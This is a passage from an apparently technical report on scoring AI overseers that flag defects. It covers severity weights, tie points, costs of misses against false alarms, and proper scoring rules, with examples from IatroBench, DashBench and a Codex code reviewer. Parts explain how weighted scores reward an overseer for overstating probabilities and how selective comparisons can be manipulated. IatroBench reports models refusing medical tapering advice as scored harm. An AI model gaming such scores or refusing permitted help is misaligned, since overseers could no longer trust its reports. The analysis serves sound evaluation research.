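Freitag and colleagues left out the "critical" level when they graded news translations from English to German and from Chinese to English. They argued that its meaning often depends on how people will use the translation. They also expected raters' distinctions between major and critical errors to be highly subjective, but did not test this. Their reasoning is strongest for general-purpose translation, where nobody knows what a mistake will lead to. In an oversight experiment with a definite setting, raters can judge the consequences if the experimenters describe them.

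The raters differed even without a critical level. For each pair of languages, six professional translators marked errors as major, minor or neutral, which the researchers converted into a total penalty. The raters' average penalties ranged from 15% below the overall mean to 23% above it for English to German, and from 29% below to 26% above for Chinese to English. These gaps also reflect how many errors each rater found, and the raters did not all read the same documents, so the figures are only a rough guide to disagreement about severity.

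AI models could label defects more cheaply than people, but they can rate severity differently. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 25 university students and several AI models to rate Chinese image captions from 0 to 100, with lower scores for worse captions. Each caption contained one error about a person's age, gender, type of clothing or clothing colour. On average, people scored colour errors 16.3 points lower than age errors. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored colour errors 1.7 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. ByteDance's Doubao scored them lower, as people did, but by only 7.3 points.

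The models' scores also depended on what they compared the caption with. GPT-4o gave captions with an age error about 46 points when it saw the image, and 78 when it saw a correct written description instead. People's scores hardly changed, at 53 and 51. If experimenters had labelled every caption scoring below 50 as seriously wrong, GPT-4o's average score for an age error would have counted as seriously wrong with the image but not with the description.

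These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The human rankings also differed between studies. The students considered gender errors the worst, while participants in an earlier study by van Miltenburg and colleagues (2020) chose colour errors. Sun and colleagues suggest differences in the experimental set-up as a reason. The students rated the quality of captions and had no consequences to judge, so neither ranking was about harm.

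*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), a benchmark of harm from missing medical information, comes closer to the problem of labelling dangerous defects. It tested AI models on 60 medical scenarios and scored omissions from 0, for an answer that gives the user a workable way forward, to 4, for a complete refusal to engage. Two physicians, one of them Gringras, scored 100 answers without knowing which model had written them. An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, used the same instructions. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for close scores, was 0.578 between the two physicians, and 0.571 and 0.745 between the AI judge and each physician. When only identical scores counted as agreement, the physicians' kappa was 0.326.

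By this test, the AI judge was about as reliable as a physician. Gringras also had a second AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, score answers by a different procedure. Opus first checked which of the scenario's six to eight essential actions an answer contained and then scored the omission. Opus found some harm in 551 of 767 answers that both models scored. Gemini gave 477 of those 551 answers (86.6%) a score of zero.

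One scenario shows how this could happen. A patient has ten days of the sedative alprazolam left, cannot see a new psychiatrist for six weeks, and has a family doctor who won't prescribe it. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, so the patient asks for a schedule to reduce the dose. Opus, one of the models under test, refused to give one but warned of the danger and suggested other ways to reach a prescriber. When Opus later scored these answers, it gave them a 2, while Gemini gave them a 0.

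Gringras attributes the difference to a rule in Gemini's instructions. The rule caps an answer's score at 1 if the answer offers "at least one concrete, actionable path forward", and advice to go to an emergency department can count. The two physicians had the same rule and also gave a 0 to an answer of this kind. Their agreement with the AI judge therefore shows that all three applied the instructions similarly, but it doesn't show that the instructions measured harm correctly.

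The rule is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In a separate check of 351 answers, Opus scored omissions 0.50 points higher than Gemini on average, and Gringras found that the choice of AI judge affected scores even with identical instructions. The study also doesn't establish that Opus was right, because no physician scored the answers using Opus's procedure and only one physician wrote the lists of essential actions.

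AI judges do not consistently err in one direction. Wang's judges exaggerated the severity of factual errors, while Gemini may have overlooked harmful omissions, so experimenters cannot correct AI labels by moving them all up or down. They need to compare a sample of the labels with expert judgements of the actual consequences. Before the experts see the scoring scale, they can write down what would probably happen to the patient in each case. The scale needs to change if it gives a zero to a case where they expect seizures.

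## Choosing severity weights

A severity weight is the number of points a defect of a given severity counts for. Once experimenters have labelled every reference defect minor, major or critical, they can choose a weight for each level and score an overseer by the share of the points it collects:

severity-weighted recall = total weight of the reference defects found ÷ total weight of all reference defects

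With weights of 1 for a minor defect, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one (1:5:25), the test in the running example contains 200 × 1 + 90 × 5 + 10 × 25 = 900 points. Overseer A found 180 minor, 80 major and two critical defects, for 630 points, or 70.0%. Overseer B found 120 minor, 75 major and nine critical defects, for 720 points, or 80.0%. With plain recall, where every defect has a weight of 1, A was ahead by 87.3% to 68.0%.

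Only the ratios between the weights matter, so 1:5:25 and 2:10:50 would give the same scores. At 1:5:25, catching one critical flaw counts as much as catching five major or 25 minor ones. In the clinic's record program, an overseer that misses a hidden drug allergy but reports 25 misspelt labels would score the same as one that finds the allergy and misses the labels. An experimenter who thinks the second overseer is better needs a higher critical weight. The score doesn't count false alarms, which need their own penalty.

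The calculation above adds up the points of all outputs before dividing. Wu and colleagues instead score each NOHARM case separately and then average the scores. That works because each case has about 42 possible actions of differing importance. But if every output contains a single planted defect, the weighted recall for an output is either 0% or 100%, whatever the defect's weight, so the average is the same as unweighted recall. Experimenters who plant one defect per output should therefore add up the points across outputs before dividing.

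### The weight at which two overseers tie

Mild weights may leave the ranking unchanged. At 1:2:4, A scores 348 of 420 points (82.9%) and B scores 306 (72.9%). A earns 60 points for catching 60 more minor defects than B and another 10 for catching five more major ones, while B earns only 28 for catching seven more critical defects. Minor defects are worth 200 points in total and critical ones only 40, because there are far more minor defects.

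To find where the lead changes, let a minor defect count 1, a major one m and a critical one c. A then has 180 + 80m + 2c points and B has 120 + 75m + 9c. The two are equal when 7c = 60 + 5m, so they tie at

c = (60 + 5m) ÷ 7

If m is 5, A and B tie at a critical weight of about 12.1, and B leads at any higher weight. The tie is at 10 if m is 2 and at about 14.3 if m is 8. A major defect should never count for less than a minor one, so m is at least 1 and the tie cannot fall below about 9.3. A therefore leads under any scheme that counts a critical defect as nine minor ones or fewer, whatever weight it gives major ones.

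The tie point also depends on how many minor defects the test contains. Suppose it had 2,000 instead of 200, and the overseers still found 90% and 60% of them. A's lead on minor defects would grow from 60 to 600, and with m at 5 the tie point would move from 12.1 to 89.3. A would now win at 1:5:25, although neither overseer's detection rates had changed. A set of weights therefore means little unless the experimenters also publish the number of defects at each level.

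They could avoid this by averaging the recall for each level, so that each level contributes a third of the score. A would get 66.3% and B 77.8%, and adding more minor defects of the same kind wouldn't change either score. But the relative weights of the defects would then depend on how many the test has at each level. With 200 minor defects, the average is equivalent to weights of about 1:2:20, and with 2,000, about 1:22:200.

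### Where existing weights come from

The weights 1, 5 and 25 come from translation grading. Freitag and colleagues fixed the weight of a minor error at 1 and tried weights for a major error from 1 to 10, the value the Multidimensional Quality Metrics standard recommends. For each weight, they resampled the ratings to see how stable the ranking of translation systems was. They chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking with the ability to tell the systems apart.

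Freitag and colleagues gave a penalty of 25 to any passage so garbled that raters could not mark individual errors in it. Raters could mark at most five errors in any passage, so 25 is also the penalty for five major errors and the worst score a passage can get. Freitag and colleagues had no critical level, so an experimenter who gives critical defects a weight of 25 is using the number for a different purpose.

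They also set a weight of 0.1 for minor punctuation errors, which do not change the meaning and are easy for software to correct. Punctuation accounted for 20.3% of the errors that raters marked in the English-to-German translations, but only 1.6% of the machine translations' penalty points. The relative weight of minor and major errors had little effect on the ranking, since a score based on major errors alone put the systems in almost the same order as the full score.

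Other researchers adopted the main weights. In *The Devil is in the Errors*, Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues (2023) asked a language model to list the errors in a translation. They then calculated the score with a penalty of 5 for each major error and 1 for each minor one, so the model did not have to produce a score.

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, pointed out two faults in this sum. A text repeated twice gets twice the penalty, although the translation is no worse. Raters may also mark one mistake in two places, as when a wrong German verb also makes the auxiliary verb wrong. Severity-weighted recall avoids the first fault because a longer text increases both the total weight and the weight found. It does not avoid the second, so experimenters have to merge duplicate marks before scoring.

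Kocmi and colleagues had raters mark the errors in a translation and then rate it directly from 0 to 100. In a trial with 13 English-to-German translations of each text, these ratings agreed with an expert ranking on 94.9% of pairs, more often than a score calculated from the same raters' error marks. Raters who score directly still apply weights of their own. They gave 86 to a translation that left out a speaker's label and 17 to one that turned chard into lard and collards into cabbages.

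WMT, the annual conference that runs the field's main comparison of translation systems, now uses a version of this method for its human scores. WMT26 (2026) explains that raters see three translations side by side, mark minor and major errors, and then rate each translation from 0 to 100. Older practice is still in use, since *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes both the error sum and the direct rating as de facto gold standards at WMT.

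A WMT task that closely resembles an oversight experiment still uses fixed weights. Programs look for translation errors, and the organisers compare the results with human marks. For WMT26, the organisers planned to count a minor error as 0.25 and a major one as 1 in both precision and recall, with partial credit for finding an error but getting its severity wrong. To turn a list of errors into a quality score, they take 2.5 points off 100 for a minor error and 10 for a major one. Both rules use a ratio of 1:4, and neither has a critical level. *In the Blind* (2026) counted 561,481 error marks in the 2026 human evaluation, of which 49.1% were major. At 1:4, those major errors carry 79% of the total weight.

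NOHARM weights mild, moderate and severe harm at 1:8:24. Wu and colleagues found these weights by a grid search. They ranked all the AI systems under many combinations of weights, then compared each ranking with those from neighbouring combinations using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. They chose the lowest weights that reached a tau of 0.95. With 20 systems, about five of the 190 pairs would swap order at that level.

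In 2026 the American delivery company DoorDash published DashBench, a benchmark for AI code reviewers built from 105 of its past code changes. It gives a critical defect a weight of 4, a high-severity one 2, a medium one 1 and a low one 0.5. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* uses the same four weights. DoorDash explains why severe defects should count for more, but not why each level should count for exactly twice the level below.

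The company reports that its production reviewer, in which one Claude model flags suspicious code and another investigates it, reached a weighted recall of 53.6%, against 30.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 working alone. The reference defects are real issues found by at least one review, so a flaw that every review missed does not lower any score.

DashBench has 40 critical, 136 high, 271 medium and 385 low-severity defects. Under DoorDash's weights, the low-severity defects are worth 192.5 points in total and the critical ones 160. A reviewer that found every low-severity defect and nothing else would therefore outscore one that found every critical defect and nothing else.

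Factory inspectors used much steeper weights long before AI. Harold Dodge and Mary Torrey of Bell Telephone Laboratories described such a system in *A Check Inspection and Demerit Rating Plan* (1956), which assigns 100, 50, 10 or 1 demerits to a defect, depending on its class. The top class includes defects that make a product unfit for use, and the bottom class includes small flaws in its finish. Inspectors compare the demerits per unit with the usual level to detect drops in quality. For that purpose, keeping the weights the same from month to month matters more than whether a very serious defect is exactly 100 times as bad as a slight one.

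### Stable rankings and estimated costs

Freitag et al. and Wu et al. both looked for stable rankings, but they tested different kinds of stability. Freitag et al. asked whether the ranking would hold with a different sample of ratings. This test tends to count against heavy weights on rare defects, because a few lucky finds or unlucky misses can then change the score. If the defects are independent, A's score in the running example has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points with equal weights and 3.9 points with weights of 1:5:25.

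Wu and colleagues asked whether the ranking would hold with slightly different weights. This check can favour heavy weights. If the grid uses equal steps, going from 24 to 25 changes a weight by about 4%, while going from 2 to 3 changes it by 50%. The smaller change will usually affect the ranking less, whether or not 24 is a sensible weight for severe harm.

Neither test uses any information about harm, so a score that gave critical defects a weight of zero could still produce a very stable ranking. Wu and colleagues liken their score to a patient-safety measure from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality that weights complications by their volume and harm, but the two scores are alike only in form. Wu and colleagues chose their multipliers by searching for stability, so 1:8:24 is not evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

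A stable ranking suggests that the same systems would probably come out on top if somebody repeated the test or changed the weights a little. That may be all a public leaderboard needs, since its makers don't know where people will use the systems. But stability cannot support the claim that the top system prevents the most harm.

That claim requires weights based on estimated costs. Suppose the clinic expects a missed minor defect to cost £20 in staff time, a major one £200, and a critical one £50,000 in treatment and compensation. The weights are then 1:10:2,500. A scores 22.9% and B scores 89.5%, close to their recall on critical defects alone. The defects A found would have cost £119,600 if missed, and those B found would have cost £467,400.

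These figures support the claim that B prevents more harm in this clinic, if the estimates are about right and the defects in the test resemble those in the clinic's real work. They don't show whether B would prevent more harm at a software company where missed defects have different consequences. They are also noisier, because nearly the whole score comes from ten defects.

The estimate for critical defects is usually the least certain, but the clinic only needs to know whether the cost is above or below the tie point. With a major weight of 10, A and B tie at a critical weight of about 15.7, or £314 per critical defect. If the clinic is confident that a hidden allergy costs it more than £314, it doesn't have to decide whether the cost is £5,000 or £50,000.

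### Severity levels as ranks

The labels minor, major and critical rank defects but don't measure how far apart the levels are, just as places in a race don't measure the gaps between runners' times. Multiplying or adding ranks as though they were quantities can give absurd results, as critics of industrial risk scoring have argued in detail.

Engineers use the risk priority number to decide which possible failure of a product to deal with first. They rate each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, and multiply the three ratings. John Bowles argued in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis* (2003) that the result has no clear meaning, because a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. A failure with a severity of 10 and ratings of 2 for the others gets 10 × 2 × 2 = 40.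 A much milder failure with a severity of 3 and ratings of 4 for the others gets 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 and takes priority.

Tony Cox made a related case against risk matrices in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A risk matrix is a grid that combines a category for likelihood with a category for harm. One might count a probability above 10% as high and a loss above £1 million as high. It would then rate an 11% chance of losing £1.1 million, which is high in both categories, as worse than a 9% chance of losing £9 million, which is high only in loss. Yet the first risk has an expected loss of £121,000 and the second £810,000. Cox showed that when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can lead to decisions that are worse than random.

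The objection applies fully to an experimenter who numbers the levels 1, 2 and 3 and uses those numbers as weights. It applies less to one who chooses weights of 1, 5 and 25 and says that a critical defect is as harmful as 25 minor ones, because readers can examine and reject that claim. The experimenter still needs grounds for the claim, though, and using one weight per level treats all defects in a level as equally bad.

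Some comparisons can be settled by the order of the severity levels alone. If one overseer finds more critical defects, more critical and major defects combined, and more defects in total, it has the higher severity-weighted recall under any weights that rise with severity. B found nine critical defects to A's two, and 84 critical or major ones to A's 82, but only 204 defects in total to A's 262. Which of the two is better therefore depends on the size of the weights.

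DoorDash's main result passes this test, because no set of weights that rises with severity could put GPT-5.5 ahead of the production reviewer. The published recall at each level implies that the production reviewer found 25 critical defects and GPT-5.5 found 15. The counts were 93 and 91 for critical and high-severity defects combined, 238 and 146 with medium ones added, and 436 and 162 for all defects.

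Another of DoorDash's comparisons does depend on the weights. A cheaper set-up, in which Kimi K2.6 flagged suspicious code and Claude Opus 4.8 checked it, found 29 critical defects, four more than the production reviewer. It found fewer defects at every other severity level, and its weighted recall was lower, at 45.8%. If the other weights stay the same, the two set-ups tie when a critical defect counts for about 21 medium ones instead of four. A company that weights critical defects more heavily than that would score the cheaper set-up higher, although a difference of four defects out of 40 could easily be chance.

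Where the weights do matter, experimenters can publish a sensitivity table, which repeats the score under several sets of weights and lets readers see which conclusions survive. For the running example, it looks like this:

| Minor : major : critical | Source of the weights | A | B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | Plain recall | 87.3% | 68.0% |
| 1 : 2 : 4 | Doubling at each level, as at DoorDash | 82.9% | 72.9% |
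| 1 : 5 : 12.1 | Tie point for a major weight of 5 | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| 1 : 8 : 24 | NOHARM | 74.8% | 80.7% |
| 1 : 5 : 25 | Numbers from translation grading | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 : 10 : 100 | Three of the four demerit classes | 56.2% | 84.3% |
| 1 : 10 : 2,500 | The clinic's invented costs | 22.9% | 89.5% |

Readers can use this table without accepting any one row, by asking whether a critical defect is at least as bad as about a dozen minor ones. A hidden allergy, for example, is clearly worse than a dozen misspelt labels. If the tie had come at weights of 1:5:2,000, reasonable people could disagree about the winner, and the experimenters should not name one.

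Several recent benchmarks publish checks of this kind, but they vary the weights on parts of a score, not on levels of severity. *StoreBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that run an online shop, ranked seven models under three sets of weights. Only the models in fifth and sixth place, which were closely matched, changed places. *MedEvoEval* (2026) tried 66 combinations of weights for simulated doctors' diagnoses, evidence and treatment plans. Six of them changed the ranking of the four models, always by swapping the same two, and all six gave the treatment plan at least 80% of the weight.

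Such a check can also show which weight most needs justification. *CAPE* (2026), a system for ranking software vulnerabilities by risk, changed one weight at a time in 30 cases. The typical ranking hardly changed, with a median tau of at least 0.93. But tau fell below 0.90 in more than a third of the cases when the weight on either of two factors was halved. One of those factors was how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw. In the running example, the critical weight most needs justification. With a major weight of 5, halving the critical weight from 25 to 12.5 shrinks B's lead from 10 percentage points to 0.3.

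As with the severity labels, experimenters should choose the rows of the table before they see any results.

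## Pricing misses against false alarms

In the running example, an overseer that reports a defect in every line of every output would find all 300 reference defects and get a severity-weighted recall of 100%, even if it also raised 5,000 false alarms. Increasing the weight of critical defects doesn't help, because false alarms still don't lower the score.

Meteorologists have the same problem with storm warnings. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, point out that always warning gives the best detection rate and never warning gives the best false-alarm rate. Setting a target for each can also backfire. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology aims to warn of at least 70% of dangerous fire weather conditions, with no more than 40% of its warnings being false. If a region is comfortably meeting the first target but failing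 the second late in the year, its forecasters have the best chance of meeting both if they warn only when they are almost certain. An overseer with separate targets for recall and precision could have the same reason not to report a possible critical flaw.

Experimenters can avoid this by putting a price on each kind of error and adding up the costs.

### The total cost of an overseer's errors

An asymmetric loss is a cost rule under which a miss and a false alarm carry different penalties. If the severity weights are the price of the misses, an overseer's total cost is

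total cost = total weight of the missed defects + (cost of one false alarm × number of false alarms)

Both parts use the same unit, so a false-alarm penalty of 0.5 means two false alarms do as much harm as one missed minor defect. The penalty should reflect the time somebody spends checking the report, any delay to the work, and the risk that a needless repair breaks something.

At weights of 1:5:25, Overseer A's misses total 20 × 1 + 10 × 5 + 8 × 25 = 270 points, and Overseer B's total 80 × 1 + 15 × 5 + 1 × 25 = 180 points. B's total is 90 points lower, but B raised 120 more false alarms. B therefore has the lower overall penalty only if each false alarm counts for less than 90 ÷ 120 = 0.75 points, or three quarters of a missed minor defect.

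The table compares A and B with an overseer that reports everything, at the price of 5,000 false alarms, and one that reports nothing.

| Cost of one false alarm | A | B | Reports everything | Reports nothing |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.02 | 270.6 | 183 | 100 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 285 | 255 | 2,500 | 900 |
| 0.75 | 292.5 | 292.5 | 3,750 | 900 |
| 2 | 330 | 480 | 10,000 | 900 |

The last two columns show whether an overseer is worth having. If its total cost is above 900, people would be better off without it. If false alarms add so little to the total that reporting everything gives the lowest total cost, people would do better to check every line themselves.

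The limit of 0.75 depends on the severity weights. At the clinic's estimated costs from the previous section, A's misses cost £402,400 and B's cost £54,600, so B is better unless a false alarm costs more than about £2,900. Dismissing a false alarm is unlikely to cost the clinic that much. With weights of 1:5:25 and the clinic's £20 for a minor defect, the limit would be only £15, roughly the cost of a short staff check.

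### How likely a defect must be before it is worth reporting

The same costs determine how sure an overseer should be before it reports a suspected defect. Let p be the probability that the defect is real, C_miss the cost of missing it and C_fa the cost of a false alarm. If the overseer stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_miss. If it reports the defect, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fa. Reporting is cheaper when

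p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_fa

which rearranges to

p > C_fa ÷ (C_fa + C_miss)

If the penalty is 0.5 points for a false alarm and 25 for a critical miss, an overseer should report a possible critical defect when the chance that it is real is above 0.5 ÷ 25.5, or about 2%. For example, out of 51 suspicions that each have a 1 in 51 chance of being real, about one will be real and 50 will be false. Reporting all 51 adds 25 points in penalties for false alarms, the same as the penalty for missing the one real defect.

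With the same false-alarm penalty, the threshold is about 9% for a major defect and 33% for a minor one. An overseer often won't know the severity for certain, but it can use the expected weight. Suppose a suspicion has a 10% chance of being real, and a real defect would have a 20% chance of being critical and an 80% chance of being minor. The expected weight is 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 1 = 5.8 points, so staying silent loses 0.58 points on average and reporting loses 0.45. The overseer should therefore report this suspicion, but not a 10% suspicion of a defect that would certainly be minor.

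Taggart and colleagues derive an equivalent rule from an older model of weather decisions. Someone can pay C for protection against a storm that would otherwise cost them L. A false alarm wastes C. A miss costs L − C more than a correct warning, because they would still have paid C for protection after a correct warning. Putting these costs into the formula gives a threshold of C ÷ L. If sandbags cost £100 and a flood would do £2,000 of damage, it pays to buy them when the chance of a flood is above 5%.

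Unlike the calculation above, Taggart and colleagues' scoring system uses the same ratio of miss penalty to false-alarm penalty at every warning level, so a false alarm about a more serious event also carries a larger penalty. With a ratio of 3 to 1, a forecaster should warn when the probability is above 25%, whether the event is heavy rain or very heavy rain. For public warnings, they advise against using a different ratio for each level.

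Whether overseers should use one ratio depends on what happens after a report. If somebody spends ten minutes on each report, a false alarm wastes about the same amount of time whatever severity the overseer claimed, and the threshold should fall as severity rises. But if a report of a critical defect stops a product launch, a false one could do far more harm than a false report of a misspelling. The experimenter should then set a separate false-alarm penalty for each claimed severity.

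Taggart and colleagues tested their score on two years of rainfall forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales. They compared an automated system with the official forecasts, which meteorologists edit by hand. The automated system gave no warning for 37 of the 114 very heavy falls, while the official forecasts gave none for 13. But the official forecasts contained 531 warnings for days without heavy rain, compared with 205 from the automated system. When a miss counts three times as much as a false alarm and very heavy rain gets extra weight, the penalties calculated from the published counts are about 555 points for the automated system and 567 for the official forecasts. The researchers found no statistically significant difference. The same official warnings would have had the lower penalty if a miss had counted more than about 3.2 times as much as a false alarm.

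### The forecaster's dilemma

Some overseers give the probability that each output has a defect, instead of only reporting a defect or not. A probability is more informative because people who weigh misses and false alarms differently can each apply their own threshold to it. But scoring probabilities also creates a new way for a severity-weighted score to go wrong.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs contain a critical flaw. A careful overseer states a 60% chance of a flaw for each of those 50 and 2% for each of the rest. Another overseer states 100% for all 1,000. If the experimenters look only at the 50 flawed outputs, the second overseer seems perfect and the first seems hesitant. A test in which every output has a planted critical flaw has the same fault, because an overseer can be right every time by always reporting one.

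*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) is named after the position of forecasters whom the public judges only after a disaster. Always predicting a disaster then becomes a good strategy. One of the paper's examples is the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter in 2012, but Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later.

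The effect appeared in a simulation of 10,000 cases. One forecaster used all the information available about each outcome, and another added 2.5 to the first one's forecasts. This was a large exaggeration, since most outcomes lay between −2 and 2. Over all the cases, the average error was 0.64 for the honest forecaster and 2.51 for the exaggerator. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, the exaggerator had the lower average error, 1.16 compared with 1.35.

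They found a similar reversal in real forecasts of American economic growth from 1985 to 2011. A model whose parameters changed over time was the best of four over the whole period, but a simpler model with fixed parameters scored better in roughly the tenth of quarters with the weakest growth. This evidence is less conclusive than the simulation, because nobody knows the true probabilities and the simpler model might be better at forecasting downturns. The dilemma is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict. In the simulation, the reversal disappeared when the honest forecaster had enough information about the extreme cases to score best on those too.

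### Why weighting by outcome rewards exaggeration

Including the harmless outputs isn't enough if the flawed ones then get a much larger weight. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who wants the best expected score can do no better than state the probability they actually believe. It is strictly proper if every other statement gives a worse expected score. In symbols, let p be the probability the overseer believes, q the one it states, and S the penalty. The rule is proper if

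p × S(q, flaw) + (1 − p) × S(q, no flaw)

is lowest at q = p, for every value of p.

Squared error passes this test. If an overseer reports a probability q that there is a flaw, its penalty is (1 − q)² if there is one and q² if there isn't. If its actual estimate is p, its expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest when q equals p. The average penalty over all outputs is called the Brier score.

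Now suppose the experimenters multiply the penalty by 25 for outputs with a critical flaw and by 1 for the others. An overseer that believes there is a 5% chance of a flaw expects a penalty of

25 × 0.05 × (1 − q)² + 1 × 0.95 × q² = 1.25(1 − q)² + 0.95q²

The expected penalty is lowest at q = 1.25 ÷ (1.25 + 0.95), or about 57%. By stating 57% instead of its honest estimate of 5%, the overseer lowers its expected penalty from 1.13 to 0.54. Lerch and colleagues show that, in general, multiplying a proper rule by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. A forecaster then minimizes its expected penalty by stating the true probability adjusted by the same weights.

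The exaggeration matters because readers may treat 57% as a real probability and weight misses more heavily a second time. If a critical miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, readers should act when the true probability of a critical flaw is above 3.8%. An overseer trained on the weighted score would state 4.8% when the true probability is 0.2%, so readers would act even though the expected harm from the flaw is far below the harm from a false alarm.

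The total-cost score doesn't have this problem. It scores decisions to report or stay silent, and an overseer minimises its expected cost by reporting exactly the defects whose probability is above the threshold. Unequal costs are legitimate in this score, but they cause trouble when experimenters multiply the errors in stated probabilities by them.

### Scoring stated probabilities properly

The simplest remedy is to separate scoring overseers from deciding which outputs to stop. Overseers state the probability of a critical flaw for every output, including those without one, and experimenters score these probabilities with an unweighted proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. Whoever uses the outputs then decides which ones to stop, based on how bad they consider a miss compared with a false alarm.

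The Brier score encourages an overseer to report the probabilities it believes, but may not measure well how it handles rare critical flaws. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that, apart from a constant factor, the Brier score equals the average loss from decisions based on the stated probabilities, taken over every threshold from 0% to 100%. Half of those thresholds are above 50%, where a false alarm counts as worse than a miss, and nobody would choose such a threshold for a flaw that could kill a patient.

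A threshold-weighted rule gives more weight to some decision thresholds than to others, without giving more weight to outputs that turn out to be flawed. Flores and colleagues propose a version of the Brier score that averages only over a plausible range of thresholds. Suppose experimenters think a false alarm is a loss of between 0.1 and 1 point and a critical miss is a loss of 25. The threshold then lies between about 0.4% and 3.8%. Flores and colleagues replace any stated probability below that range with 0.4% and any above it with 3.8%, calculate the squared error, subtract the error a perfect overseer would have after the same replacement, and divide by the width of the range.

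An overseer gets the same score for stating 10% as for stating 90%, because people would act on either figure at any threshold in the range, but stating 0.5% rather than 3% does change the score. The score is proper because an overseer cannot raise its expected score by misstating its belief. It is not strictly proper because some misstatements do not lower that expected score.

The choice of range can change which system scores best. Flores and colleagues compared four models that predict breast cancer, using the range of 1.66% to 3% over which medical guidelines differ on when to offer a preventive drug. One model, tuned to a threshold of 2%, had the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for each of the others; lower is better). Within the medical range it had the best score, 0.000545 against 0.000662. This is a single case study, but it shows that a model can be poor at estimating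 probabilities overall and still be the best choice for a particular decision.

The same idea works when an overseer estimates an amount, such as the cost of a defect. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) splits the squared-error score into one part for low decision thresholds and another for high ones, and each part still rewards an honest estimate. In a simulation, two forecasters had similar total errors of 4.14 and 4.02. For thresholds of 10 and above, their errors were 3.53 and 1.36, so the second was clearly better where the stakes were high.

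Taggart also shows that forecasters can manipulate a comparison if their own forecasts determine which cases count. For example, an agency might compare two competing teams' rainfall forecasts only when at least one forecast reaches 20 millimetres. A team that expects less rain could then forecast 20 to bring a favourable case into the comparison. If only one team's forecasts determined which cases count, that team could avoid the comparison by always forecasting slightly less than 20. Overseers could manipulate a test in the same way if experimenters scored only the outputs that at least one overseer had called critical.

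Proper rules cannot make up for missing data, though. In the simulations by Lerch and colleagues, threshold-weighted rules were generally no better than ordinary ones at detecting the better forecaster. When the sample contained no extreme outcomes, the weighted rules gave better scores to whichever forecaster assigned extreme outcomes the lower probability. An overseer that always states a 0% chance of a critical flaw would likewise win any test that contains no critical flaws.

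### OpenAI's preference for fewer false alarms

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI code reviewer that OpenAI built into Codex, its coding agent. Unlike an overseer that reports any flaw it considers 2% likely, this reviewer was designed to raise fewer false alarms, with a modest loss of recall. The team expected developers to bypass a slow or noisy reviewer, which would then catch nothing even if its recall was high in tests.

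The team wants the reviewer to make comments with a high expected benefit, which they write as

P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

Here C_saved is the harm that a correct comment prevents. Unlike the total-cost formula, this one charges for checking every comment, even a correct one. A comment is worth making if

P(correct) > (C_human verification + C_false alarm) ÷ (C_saved + C_false alarm)

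Suppose checking a comment subtracts 0.3 points from the reviewer's score, and a wrong comment subtracts another 0.2. With the weights from before, the reviewer should comment when it is at least about 42% sure of a minor defect or 2% sure of a critical one. If the penalty for checking is larger than the defect's weight, the reviewer should stay silent even when it is certain. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

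The formula therefore justifies leaving out doubtful defects only when they are minor rather than critical. The argument for a reviewer that reports fewer defects overall depends on a further claim, that each false alarm makes people less likely to read the next report.

That effect could reverse the ranking of A and B. At weights of 1:5:25, A's finds are worth 630 points and B's are worth 720. If people act on all of A's correct reports but on fewer than 87.5% of B's, A's reports prevent more harm. With the clinic's costs, B would keep its lead until people ignored about three quarters of its correct reports.

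Some evidence suggests that reviewers' attention is scarce. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. Developers reported that AI-assisted programming had increased the burden on reviewers, which could lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Using AI for review was not associated with less difficulty keeping up. But the study doesn't establish how many false alarms it takes before developers stop reading. Neither do Trębacz and colleagues, who publish no comparison of how developers treated their reviewer and a noisier version of it.

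Taggart and colleagues cite a study of weather warnings by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) in which false alarms reduced trust, but only moderately compared with the benefit of clearly stating how likely the event was. A code reviewer could similarly mark a doubtful comment as "unlikely, but would expose patient records" instead of withholding it to keep developers' trust, although developers may not respond as the public does to a weather forecast.

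### What the acceptance figures measure

OpenAI's main evidence that the reviewer is useful is how developers responded to its comments. When it commented on a proposed code change, the author changed the code in 52.7% of cases. The rate was 46% for code written entirely by Codex and 53% for code written by people. More than 80% of reactions to the comments were positive. By October 2025, the reviewer was checking over 100,000 proposed changes a day outside the company.

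These figures suggest that many comments were worth reading, but they are only a rough measure of precision. An author may ignore a correct comment because it seems wrong. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz recalls rejecting comments on her own code and finding only after an hour's work that the reviewer was right.

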